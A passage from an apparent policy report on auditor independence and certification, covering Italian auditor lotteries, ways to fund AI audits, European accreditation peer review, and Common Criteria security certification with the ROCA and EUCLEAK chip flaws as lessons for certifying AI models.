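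The closest thing to a replication comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the professional auditors who checked their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, phased in between 2012 and 2015 as existing auditors' terms ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both were 1% or less. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surplus by 8%, mostly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

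The Italian study measures budgets, not the accuracy of reports, so it doesn't directly confirm the Gujarat result. It provides more evidence on assignment, the centre of the reform. The effect was larger in towns whose previous auditor was in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, which suggests that auditors had been going easy on mayors to keep their jobs. But part of the improvement in small towns came from auditors who were new to the work. The reform was partly reversed in 2019, when large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committees.

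### Ways to pay for AI audits

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered lacked an external, independent auditor. When there is an outside auditor, the audited company usually pays it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors' independence from 0, for a company reviewing itself, to 3, for an auditor that is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has an enforceable right of access. They put most third-party audits of algorithms at 2, because the auditor is a separate organisation but the audited company pays it. Brundage and colleagues report that a mixture of company payments and philanthropy funds audits at the leading AI companies. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

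A central fund is the option closest to the Gujarat trial. Governments could finance it from taxes or from a levy on AI companies. Proper audits would raise fees, which nearly doubled in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform, including the equipment that factories bought to pollute less, at about $1,300 per factory, against benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. For AI, one comparison is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and has about £66 million a year. The weakness of a fund is that someone has to set the fee without a market price as a guide. If the fee is too low, auditors will skimp on their work, as they did in Gujarat. A levy on a handful of very large companies would also give each of them a strong interest in how the fund is run.

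Having a regulator assign the auditor costs little and can work whoever pays, including the audited company, but it is difficult to find enough auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for example, mostly tests for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A lottery among all of these organisations could pick one with the wrong expertise, and a lottery among specialists in one risk might have only two or three entrants. A newly assigned auditor would also need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of time.

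Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. They would pass the cost of the audits on in premiums. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers, which may not be the ones that matter most. PIP's insurer covered only harm in France, so an auditor working for it would have had little reason to think about patients elsewhere. An AI disaster big enough to bankrupt the developer could also exceed the limit of any policy.

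Business customers could pay instead. Banks and hospitals already have reasons to check the AI they buy. But if each customer commissions its own audit, auditors repeat the same work, and if customers share one, each has an incentive to let the others pay. Customers also care mainly about whether the product works for them, rather than whether it harms other people, such as someone who loses money to a scam written with the same model.

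Under mandatory rotation, a company must change auditors every few years but still pays them. This costs less than the other options, apart from the time each new auditor needs to learn the company's systems, but it is probably also the weakest. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Factories still chose their next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work. Rotation makes more sense when someone other than the company assigns the auditor.

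### The case for letting companies pay

Defenders of the auditee-pays model argue that auditors depend on their reputation, and that a certificate from a firm known for leniency is worth little. Even in Gujarat, there is some evidence for this. In a companion study, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some auditors working under the old system were accurate. These auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimate is imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. Most factories, however, did not hire them. Reputation may work better where a few large firms dominate, because each has more to lose, but Duflo and colleagues point out that this was not enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States without oversight by regulators.

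Liability can give auditors another reason to be careful, whoever pays them, but the PIP cases show how slowly it works. TÜV Rheinland had the money to pay damages, but Apollo Research has only about 15 to 20 staff. A court could bankrupt an organisation of that size while compensating few victims, and that risk might keep good auditors out of the field.

The best argument for the present arrangement is that it gives auditors access. A company that has picked its auditor and agreed terms with it is more willing to show it confidential material, and work can start without waiting for a new law. AI developers' participation in outside evaluations is mostly voluntary, so a developer could refuse an auditor that someone else had chosen. But as Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor that needs a developer's cooperation to see the developer's next model may feel pressure to soften a critical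 finding. That pressure would remain even if a charity paid the auditor's entire budget, unless the law gave the auditor a right to see the model.

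## How Europe's accreditation bodies check one another

If a national accreditation body is careless, other countries can end up accepting bad certificates, because they rely on its decisions. Europe's main safeguard is peer evaluation, which European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) runs using staff from other accreditation bodies. Bodies that pass can sign EA's multilateral agreement, and signatories treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own.

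### A peer evaluation, step by step

An accreditor applies separately for each activity it wants the agreement to cover, such as testing or product certification. Under EA's (2022) procedure, the accreditor must already have accredited at least one body for that activity. If it has accredited fewer than four, EA considers returning to check it sooner than usual.

First-time applicants normally go through a pre-evaluation. Two evaluators spend about three days interviewing staff, sampling records and sitting in on all or part of one assessment. If that goes well, EA's secretariat appoints a full team at least seven months before the main visit. Each member normally comes from a different country and needs at least three years' experience as an accreditation assessor. Evaluators can't take part if their own accreditation body has advised the applicant in the previous three years. The applicant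 can object to a team member, and pays for the team's travel, hotels and meals.

A team of five evaluators spends about a week on site with an accreditor that covers every activity. At the office, they read assessment files and check that the accreditor sent people with the right expertise to each job. They also watch its staff at work, attending at least one full assessment or two partial ones for every accreditation standard in the application.

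At a helmet certifier, for example, the accreditor's assessor would ask how the staff had approved a particular design, while the peer evaluator watched the assessor. The evaluator would check whether the assessor chose revealing files and noticed what was missing from them. Peer evaluators watch assessments of certifiers only at the certifiers' offices, and don't follow the certifiers' auditors to a client's factory.

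On the last day, the team presents a signed list of findings, and the accreditor can correct misunderstandings. A draft report follows within two months. An accreditor already in the agreement then has one month to respond, and a new applicant has three. When the two sides disagree because they read a clause of a standard differently, a supplement from EA (2022) explains how to involve EA's technical committees.

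Four people who were not on the evaluation team study the final report and make a recommendation to EA's Multilateral Agreement Council. Every signatory has a vote on the council, but the accreditor under evaluation and the evaluators may not vote on the case. The council can keep an accreditor in the agreement, with or without conditions such as an early return visit, or it can suspend or remove it. New signatories normally face another evaluation after two years, and existing ones every four years. Most of the next team must be new, and the same person should not lead two evaluations in a row.

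Algeria's accreditor, ALGERAC, shows how long an extension can take. It was already in the agreement for testing, calibration and inspection when a team evaluated it for management system certification in 2025. The council admitted it for that activity in the first half of 2026 (EA, 2026).

### Where the certificate is then valid

Article 11 of Regulation 765/2008, the EU's accreditation law, requires EU authorities to accept one another's accredited certificates. If Portugal's accreditor has passed EA's evaluation for testing and has accredited a Portuguese laboratory, an authority in Finland can't insist on a Finnish laboratory or repeat the accreditor's assessment.

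The duty applies separately to each activity. Iceland's accreditor has signed the agreement only for inspection, so its signature does not help an Icelandic product certifier. The duty also covers fewer countries than the agreement. EA's *Annual Report 2025* explains that Article 11 covers accreditors in the European Economic Area and in countries with a suitable agreement with the EU, whereas EA's signatories also include those of Egypt, Tunisia and Britain. The British accreditor, UKAS, remained a signatory after Brexit but lost some rights within EA, including the right to nominate its president, according to TheBigRedGuide, a trade publication. A European company can still trust a certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier, but Article 11 no longer obliges an EU authority to accept it.

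### One accreditor or several

Regulation 765/2008 also bars Europe's non-profit accreditors from competing with one another, and it allows each member state only one. That body can be part of the government, as in Austria and Finland, or a private organisation, as in Denmark and France. The EU adopted the Regulation in 2008 on the same day as a set of model provisions for product laws, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The accreditation rules apply to voluntary certificates as well as those that product laws require.

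Certifiers must use their home country's accreditor, with a few exceptions. The Dutch accreditor, Raad voor Accreditatie, will accredit a certifier from elsewhere in EA's area only if the certifier's country has no accreditor, or if its accreditor doesn't offer the activity or hasn't signed EA's agreement for it. Once the home country has an accreditor that offers the activity and has signed the agreement for it, the certifier has to transfer to that accreditor, and the Dutch body passes on information from its latest assessments.

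The case for a monopoly rests on the same conflict of interest that affected Gujarat's auditors. Certifiers pay their accreditors, so if they could also choose them, an accreditor could win customers by being lenient. A single national body also gives regulators one organisation to hold responsible. EA's *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025) credits this design with maintaining confidence across the single market, though EA is an association of these monopolies and has an interest in defending them.

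The United States lets accreditors compete, so a certifier can switch if its current accreditor is slow, expensive or unfamiliar with its field. A new field needs only one accreditor willing to invest in it, whereas a European national accreditor with a monopoly and a full workload may have little reason to hurry. The main American accreditors must still meet minimum standards, because they undergo peer evaluation through regional groups. One of these groups, the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, has procedures similar to EA's for suspending and withdrawing recognition (APAC, 2026). American regulators and large customers can also specify which accreditors they will accept.

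The Gujarat trial tested auditors, not accreditors, so it supports the European design only by analogy. The analogy seems good where certifiers gain a lot from leniency and outsiders can't easily see it. An accreditation monopoly does most harm in new fields, where it can cause delay, but the exceptions to the European rule apply in those fields. If a certifier's home accreditor didn't offer accreditation for AI certification, the certifier could apply abroad until the home accreditor did.

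The European Commission is revising the Regulation together with the EU's laws on market surveillance and standards, according to CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act*. EA accepts updates for digital technology but wants to keep the single non-profit accreditor, the ban on competition and the coverage of voluntary certificates. A separate, narrower proposal, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), would change how the Regulation deals with digitalisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to standard-setting that would cut the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four. Faster standards might do more for AI certification than changes to accreditation, since accreditors can't judge a certifier's work until they know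 what the certifier is supposed to measure.

### The worldwide agreement

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran the worldwide agreements between accreditors. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over both roles. According to EA, it had 126 accreditation bodies as full members by July.

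Global ACI's mutual recognition arrangement covers testing, inspection and certification. It builds on the regional groups, so a European accreditor that passes EA's evaluation doesn't need a second one to gain worldwide recognition. Global ACI evaluates the groups themselves, and scheduled its evaluation of EA for the second half of 2026. The evaluators come from accreditors in other regions, so accreditors check one another even at the global level, with no separate organisation above them. EA has supplied evaluators for the groups covering the Americas, the Asia-Pacific region and Africa.

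This agreement binds accreditors but not governments, so a regulator outside Europe need not honour it unless a law or treaty requires it to. The EU's trade agreement with Canada is one such treaty. It allows recognised Canadian certifiers to certify products against EU requirements, and European certifiers to do the same for Canadian requirements. EA and the Standards Council of Canada support this by exchanging information and experts under an arrangement they renewed in 2025.

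EA has also sought limits on Global ACI. In May 2026, Global ACI's chair urged EA's members to accept a revised constitution that gives national law precedence over Global ACI's requirements and bars the organisation from competing in the market. EA cared about both points partly because Europe's monopoly accreditors and America's competing ones have to work under the same agreement.

### What happens to accreditors that fall short

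EA's teams carried out 85 evaluations between 2021 and 2025, according to EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026). Six were extraordinary, meaning the council ordered them outside the normal cycle, for example because of a complaint, a major reorganisation or corrections that only another visit could confirm. EA suspended one signatory in those five years.

EA suspended Ukraine's accreditor, NAAU, in two areas, inspection and product certification, on 24 March 2021 (EA 2021). EA reported that the council reinstated it in both areas in early October. EA announced the suspension without giving a cause. Its rules require it to explain a suspension to the accreditor concerned, but not to the public.

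Two other accreditors have lost their EA membership for reasons that give little indication of the quality of their work. EA ended the membership of Belarus's accreditor because it no longer met the conditions in EA's articles of association (EA, 2024). San Marino's accreditor lost its membership in November 2025 after struggling to pay its fees on time.

A suspension is fairly mild. It normally lasts up to six months, and EA can extend it by another six. Accreditations granted in that time fall outside the agreement, but bodies accredited earlier are unaffected. Withdrawal is much harsher because certificates already issued by the country's certifiers are no longer covered by the agreement after six months, even if a particular certifier did nothing wrong. A council choosing between tolerating a weak accreditor and penalising every certifier in a country would have good reason to ask for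 more corrections first.

Most of the pressure on accreditors is less visible. In 2025, evaluators recorded 106 non-conformities, or about six per evaluation, and made 128 further comments. The council decided on 13 existing signatories that year and kept all of them. One was Italy's ACCREDIA, which kept its status for product certification and also underwent an extraordinary evaluation in 2025. Montenegro's accreditor underwent an extraordinary evaluation in the first half of 2026. Evaluators find faults that accreditors have to respond to, but it is harder to tell whether evaluators find the most important ones.

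### Leniency between colleagues

Everyone who judges an accreditor works for another accreditor or did so until recently, and their own employer will be evaluated too. Each council member therefore has some reason to treat others as it would like to be treated. The community is also small, with 182 authorised evaluators at the end of 2025, including 20 team leaders. In EA's *Peer evaluation*, the Italian team leader Sergio Guzzi calls writing the report "a very demanding moment", after which "friendships continue". Good relations help evaluators get frank answers, but they probably also make it harder to deliver a harsh verdict.

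EA describes its system as impartial and points out that the Commission and the member states oversee it. The Commission has an observer on the council, who receives the evaluation reports. EA's rules on conflicts of interest, new team members and voting make it difficult for two accreditors to trade favours. Signatories also have a reason to be strict, because a lax accreditor devalues the status they all share.

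These rules do less to counter the signatories' shared interest in protecting the agreement's reputation. A public scandal over one accreditor would embarrass the others too, so they may prefer to settle problems quietly. Evaluation reports are generally confidential. An accreditor may show its own report to interested parties, but they must also keep it confidential. Outsiders therefore can't compare what evaluators found with what later went wrong.

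Critics can also object that peer evaluation checks procedures more than results. Evaluators do watch real assessments, but they are watching an accreditor assess a certifier that has examined products such as helmets. The four people who review the report ask whether the team followed EA's procedures, classified its findings properly and supported its conclusions. The process doesn't measure how often certified products turn out to be defective. TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP likewise followed a prescribed procedure but failed to detect PIP's use of unapproved silicone gel.

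The team chooses which assessments to watch, and EA tells it to choose by technical coverage and risk rather than convenience. But the team chooses from a schedule the accreditor supplies, so the accreditor knows in advance where the evaluators will be, much as PIP knew when its auditors were coming, and can send its best assessor that day. Old files are harder to stage, because staff wrote them before they knew which ones evaluators would ask for. EA's *Guidance on file review during a peer evaluation process*, published in July 2026, covers how evaluators should select and review these files.

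Laboratories do have their results checked through proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same or matching samples and compare their answers, so one that reads low stands out. These comparisons resemble the repeat readings that exposed Gujarat's auditors. EA's evaluators look at how accreditors use the tests for laboratories and, where relevant, inspection bodies. There is no equivalent test for certifiers' decisions, although an accreditor could in principle give several certifiers the same file and see which approved the product.

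### What an AI scope would take

EA's recent work to add biobanking, the storage of biological samples for research, gives some idea of how long adding a new field can take. ISO published the biobanking standard in 2018. EA had trained evaluators and a working system by 2023, but waited for the standard to be confirmed as a harmonised European standard. Its general assembly approved the next steps in May 2025, and a survey that year found at least nine accreditors willing to undergo evaluation. Evaluations began at the end of 2025, and EA planned to open the agreement to biobanking in October 2026 if at least two accreditors had passed. On that schedule, the process would take about eight years from the standard's publication, with evaluations occupying only about the last year.

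AI may have a shorter route than biobanks, which got a new accreditation standard of their own, because an AI certifier could use an existing one, such as ISO/IEC 17065 for product certification. AI would then be a sub-scope of an activity that 38 European accreditors have already signed for. Under the 2022 procedure, an accreditor could normally add a certification sub-scope by declaring that it had introduced the sub-scope and met the requirements. Peer evaluators would look at it on their next visit, up to four years later, but might not examine it closely, because the team leader picks a sample of sub-scopes for special attention.

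This shortcut is sensible for a field close to accreditors' existing work. In April 2026, Global ACI recognised EA for verifying the carbon footprint of products, after nine European accreditors applied. They already had experience with greenhouse gas claims and could work from published standards. The shortcut suits AI less well, because experts still disagree about what to test and how. An accreditor could declare itself ready in good faith without knowing what it lacked. The rules allow for an evaluation before recognition in exceptional cases, and AI would be a good candidate.

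Before any of this, accreditors need an agreed scheme. They decide whether its requirements are clear and suitable for accredited certification, using criteria that EA set out in 2014 (EA, 2014) and is now revising. Normally the accreditor in the scheme owner's country evaluates the scheme on behalf of all the others. Since March 2025, the others can decide for themselves if that evaluation isn't finished within two years. Approval isn't always quick. EA examined about 15 voluntary schemes for renewable energy and had found 12 suitable by the end of 2025.

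An accreditor needs assessors who understand AI well enough to question a specialist. They would have to notice, for example, that a certifier had tested one version of a model and certified another, or that the developer had access to the certifier's test questions during training. Much of the accreditors' recent work on AI is instead about using it in accreditation and certification. EA's workshops in October 2025, the first of which drew almost 200 people, were about how accreditors and certifiers can use AI. A bulletin that DAkkS, Germany's accreditor, published with UKAS in March 2026 also covers certifiers' use of AI.

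Machinery is an exception. In May 2026, EA and the Commission held a workshop on the new EU machinery rules, which apply from January 2027. It covered what accreditors should look for in a notified body that assesses machines with AI-powered safety functions. Machinery is a manageable place to start because the AI has a defined task and engineers already know what a safe machine should do.

A single accreditation scope for AI may also be too broad. Someone who can test software that reads X-rays may not know how to test whether a chatbot helps people make weapons. For the EU's carbon border levy, accreditors are creating a separate scope for each group of goods, to judge whether a verifier understands how those goods are made. They could divide AI similarly. EA also objects to laws that automatically extend an accreditation from one field to another, because nobody has checked the certifier's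 competence in the second. A certifier of medical devices would therefore need to apply for an extension before claiming accreditation for AI.

Raad voor Accreditatie, the Dutch accreditation body, accredits a certifier only if it carries out the whole activity competently and demonstrates this during the assessment. An AI certifier would therefore need a real client before it was accredited. A developer might agree to be that client to get ahead of its competitors, but many would rather wait. One way to start is temporary accreditation under restrictive conditions, which the Dutch rules recognise.

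Peer evaluators, who check the accreditors, face the same shortage. They can't judge an accreditor's work on AI until the accreditor has assessed an AI certifier, and they need to attend an assessment themselves. Where there are few to attend, EA lets them do so up to a year before the main visit. They would also need training, which would be the responsibility of one of EA's technical committees. EA has about one and a half evaluators for product certification per signatory, and few of them are likely to be AI specialists. Team leaders are also scarce, and their number fell from 24 to 20 in 2025, mostly through retirement.

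Mutual recognition requires more than one capable accreditor. EA asks for two before it opens a new activity, but those two could end up evaluating only each other. With several accreditors, EA could send evaluators who had faced the same problems elsewhere and didn't expect the accreditor they were evaluating to conduct their own next review.

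## Cross-border recognition of computer security certificates

EA's agreement covers products such as helmets and lifts, which change slowly. For software and chips, governments run a separate system based on the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The system has lasted more than 25 years, longer than any other attempt to certify such products once for many countries, and has produced a large public record of the problems that arise.

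### What the laboratory evaluates

A maker begins by writing a security target, which specifies the exact version of the product, the parts the laboratory will evaluate, the security functions those parts perform, and assumptions about where customers will use the product. The laboratory evaluates the product only against this document.

This lets makers write requirements their product already meets. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the whole public archive of certificates, gives the example of a network camera certified in Norway. The evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface.

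Protection profiles limit this freedom. A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as smart cards or network devices, and does roughly what EN 1078 does for helmets. Most makers build their security target on one.

Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, set how much evidence the laboratory examines. A higher level means closer scrutiny of the same security functions, not more functions. Each level includes a grade of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which sets how capable an attacker the product should withstand. The United States no longer uses the levels and instead requires each product to conform exactly to the protection profile for its category.

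The maker chooses and pays a laboratory that holds both an accreditation and a licence from the national certification scheme. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), an account by a former evaluator at an American laboratory, describes the work. Evaluators set up the product using the maker's own manual, then run the tests. For example, a security target might list twelve encryption options, and the evaluator might find that the device offers only nine. Much of the work is provoking failures, such as presenting the device with a deliberately broken digital certificate and checking that the device rejects it for the right reason. Evaluators also search public sources for known vulnerabilities and try to exploit any that might apply.

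The laboratory sends a confidential technical report to the national scheme, traditionally a government agency, which reviews the work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The scheme publishes the security target and a shorter certification report. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Who accepts whose certificates

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 36 member countries by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. "Authorizing" members issue certificates, while "consuming" members only agree to recognise them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. Bangladesh and Cyprus joined as consuming members in the summer of 2025. Janovsky and colleagues studied an archive containing certificates from 17 issuing schemes.

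The members are governments, so they can commit their own agencies, which Global ACI's accreditors cannot do. But recognising a certificate doesn't oblige a government to buy the product. The United States buys equipment for its national security systems based on its own protection profiles, so a maker with a valid European certificate may still need another evaluation to sell there.

A country that wants to issue certificates has to demonstrate its competence on a real product. In a process called shadow certification, experts from existing issuers follow its certification body through a live evaluation, reading the laboratory's findings and watching how the body questions them. Established issuers face a similar check about every five years. Like EA's peer evaluations, the process relies on peers who will be evaluated themselves. But these experts look more closely at the product than EA's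 evaluators do, and can see whether the certification body accepted a weak test.

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) used to recognise one another's certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4). A revision in September 2014 lowered the limit to EAL2, except for products evaluated strictly against a "collaborative" protection profile, which experts from several countries write together. Without such a profile, a German chip certified at EAL5 counts only as EAL2 in Japan. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, not the British certifier), gives the terms.

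The main reason for the change was to make certificates comparable. At higher levels, more depends on the evaluator's skill and on what the maker put in its security target, so EAL4 certificates from two countries could represent very different amounts of work. A collaborative profile specifies the tests, which makes the results easier to reproduce, but the evaluations are less thorough. They assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, while the products submitted for certification often attract much more capable attackers.

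### Deeper recognition in Europe

A smaller group of European states kept recognising certificates at higher assurance levels. Their agreement, SOG-IS (2010), covers any product up to EAL4, and goes up to EAL7 in two technical domains. One is for smart cards and similar chips, and the other is for devices with tamper-resistant casings, such as payment terminals. Recognition above EAL4 was easier in these domains because a few countries had laboratories that specialised in them.

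The EU has replaced the national schemes behind that agreement with a single scheme, EUCC. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes it as voluntary and built on SOG-IS. Thales' *Introducing EUCC* reports that it went live on 27 February 2025 and that France issued the first two certificates six weeks later. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the EU's national schemes have been barred from issuing new certificates of their own since the start of March 2026. By August 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 74 EUCC certificates. For comparison, Janovsky and colleagues counted 1,631 active Common Criteria certificates worldwide in 2023.

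Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 created EUCC, which has two assurance levels. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN 1 or 2, and "high" to AVA_VAN 3, 4 or 5.

EUCC also opens certification to private companies. One of them, atsec, is accredited and authorised to certify products up to AVA_VAN 4. *Our First EUCC Certificate* reports that atsec issued its first certificate, at the "substantial" level, for a program that erases files. The company has also approved two laboratories in its own corporate group, in Sweden and Germany, and plans to work with both. The same group can therefore test and certify a product without a government agency reviewing each case. This makes supervision of the certifier by the accreditor and the national authority more important.

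Manufacturers that sell outside Europe still care about the worldwide arrangement. In March 2025, its members agreed on how it would coexist with EUCC, and CSEC, Sweden's certification body, has published procedures based on those terms. The EU rules may change again soon. *EUCC* (Viou, 2026) describes a January 2026 Commission proposal to speed up the adoption and maintenance of certification schemes.

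### ROCA

In 2017, researchers disclosed that many chips made by Infineon, a German company, generated weak cryptographic keys. Their attack, ROCA, worked against the widely used RSA system, in which a public key is the product of two large secret primes. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the public key. To save time, Infineon's software built each prime *p* with a formula:

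*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed product of small primes, and only *k* and *a* are random, so far fewer primes are possible than with a free choice. An attacker could compute the private key from the public key alone. For a key of 2,048 bits, a common length, this would cost at most about $40,000 in computing time.

The flaw had been in chips certified at EAL5 and above since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, the discoverers' page at CRoCS. Janovsky and colleagues link 16 certificates directly to the flaw, so at least 16 successful evaluations missed it. Another 119 certificates refer to those 16, though some of the products they cover may not use the faulty code.

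The Common Criteria do not cover the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms unless a national scheme adds its own check. A laboratory could therefore confirm that the software generated primes as documented without anyone checking whether the formula was safe. Patel identifies a more general cause, which is that the standard can require evaluators to search for flaws, form hypotheses and test them, but no procedure guarantees that they will find a flaw nobody has thought of. How deeply they look depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time left, which the maker pays for.

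Estonia's experience shows how hard it was to trace the flaw through the certificates. The country's identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online, contained an affected chip. A June 2017 warning to all EU members named two products that another company had built on Infineon's chips, but it didn't name Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software, so following the references from the named products didn't lead to it. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began replacing their digital certificates, as anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) recounts.

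### EUCLEAK

Seven years later, another flaw came to light in Infineon's chips. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in. The attack exploits ECDSA, a method of digital signature. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number *k* and computes:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, *r* is the other half of the signature, and *N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key, *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

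The time the chip took to compute *k*⁻¹ varied slightly with *k*, and Roche read these differences from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had tried to disguise *k* by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was too small. An attacker needs to open the device, record it for a few minutes with equipment costing about €10,000, and then run computations for about a day. Roche stresses that using an affected key is still safer than using none.

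Evaluators missed this flaw in about 80 evaluations and just under 30 reviews of product updates between 2010 and 2024. All the evaluations were at AVA_VAN 4 or 5, the two strictest grades. Nobody had published an attack of this type on the algorithm Infineon used, and a 2020 cryptography paper had described the algorithm as considered safe. This only partly excuses the evaluators, because Roche began by noticing a classic warning sign, that a very sensitive operation took a varying amount of time, and they could read source code that Roche never saw. However, the project took two years, with long pauses, and few laboratories could spend that long on one operation.

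The 80 evaluations also weren't fully independent of one another, because evaluators can reuse parts of earlier evaluations and the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product. As with auditors who share blind spots, the 80 evaluations probably provided only as much assurance as far fewer independent ones would have, especially for code that hardly changed in 14 years.

When one country relies on another's certificate, it can also accept a mistake of this kind. In 2018, Norway certified a Feitian smart card at EAL5 with additions. The card was built on an Infineon chip certified in Germany, and Roche used a card of this type to develop the attack. Shadowing the German or Norwegian scheme would probably not have helped, since the visiting experts knew of no attack on the algorithm either.

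### Certificates and later vulnerabilities

Two famous failures are too few to show how certified products usually fare. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software to check 5,356 current and expired certificates against the main American vulnerability database. It matched 362 of them to at least one vulnerability. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

The database published 59% of these vulnerabilities after the product's certification date. More surprisingly, the other 41% were already public by then. Some of those products may have contained fixes that their documents don't mention, and some of the flaws may have been in parts that the evaluation didn't cover.

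Products with a higher assurance level had about as many vulnerabilities as the rest (a correlation of −0.02), but their vulnerabilities were less severe on average (−0.28). Stricter versions of some individual requirements, including independent testing and control of product versions, were also correlated with lower severity (−0.24 to −0.35).

This is modest evidence that strict evaluation helps prevent the worst flaws, though the result could also reflect the kinds of companies and products that aim for higher levels. The study compares certified products only with one another, so it can't show whether they are safer than uncertified ones. It also excludes smart cards from this analysis because their makers seldom report flaws to the database. Many of the most strictly evaluated products, including those affected by ROCA, are therefore missing.

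### When a patch breaks the certificate

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the maker releases a security patch, customers who install it no longer have the certified version, and those who don't are running software with a publicly known vulnerability. A purchasing rule that requires certified products can therefore discourage people from fixing security flaws.

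The oldest remedy is assurance continuity. The maker analyses the effect of a change to the product. If the scheme agrees that the change is minor, it adds a maintenance report to the certificate without a new evaluation. After a major change, the laboratory must evaluate the product again. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance reports for products in which someone had found a vulnerability after certification. One update fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the manual's instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Several reports classed the flaw as outside the evaluated part of the product, for reasons given only in a confidential analysis.

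Maintenance reviews are also poorly suited to finding old flaws because they focus on changes. The German and Dutch schemes deal with ageing more directly. When a certified product builds on other certified components, both schemes require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in the chain every 18 months, according to *Chain of trust* (2024), a follow-up to the archive study.

France and Germany also offer "fixed-time" certification, in which the laboratory has a set amount of time to evaluate a product. They recognise each other's results under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*. A short evaluation is easier to repeat for a new version, but it finds fewer flaws.

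EUCC lets a maker have its patching process evaluated along with the product. The maker can then release a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still reviewing it. This greatly eases the conflict between patching quickly and staying certified, though the certificate still refers to a named version. Patel also proposes that products include a command that reports whether they are still in their certified configuration, as some already do.

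Owners can't update a YubiKey's software, so a patch never takes a key outside its certified version. But this also means that keys shipped with software older than version 5.7, which Yubico released in May 2024, will have the EUCLEAK flaw until their owners replace them.

Nobody has yet found a good way to certify online services that change every day. A certifier could assess the process that produces each version and spot-check the results, or certify a small core that rarely changes. Patel points out that under either option, a certificate would mean less than it does now.

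### Which parts suit AI models

Much of what surrounds an AI model is ordinary software and hardware. A laboratory could use the Common Criteria today to evaluate the access controls on a developer's servers or the chips that store its encryption keys.

The model itself is a poor fit. A security target works because it is a list evaluators can check item by item. Patel argues that this method fails for AI components because they learn their behaviour from data, and people discover their typical failures rather than specifying them in advance. It is unclear what a requirement should state even for a simple image classifier. A maker could at least claim that a program detects fractures in X-rays from certain scanners with a given error rate. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, so no one can list all its behaviours. A target limited to a few tasks could be accurate and still,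 like the Norwegian camera's, omit what matters most to users.

Updates to AI systems are also harder to certify. An engineer can often show that a change to a product's log-in screen doesn't affect its encryption. But retraining a model changes parameters that affect many of its behaviours, so a developer can't easily show that an update is minor. A certifier would have to repeat the tests, whatever the law says about when a changed system needs a new assessment. Many AI tests run automatically, though, so repeating them could cost far less than a second Common Criteria evaluation.

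Some features of computer security certification would work well for AI systems. A public document could name the exact model version, its instructions, its tools and its safety filters, and list everything the laboratory did not examine. Certificates could grade safeguards by the skill of the attackers they withstood and the time those attackers spent, as AVA_VAN does. Companies that build on a certified model could cite its certificate so that they hear quickly about new flaws, provided the citations cover shared components as well as finished products. Shadow certification also suits a young field, because experts from different countries can compare their methods on a real model.

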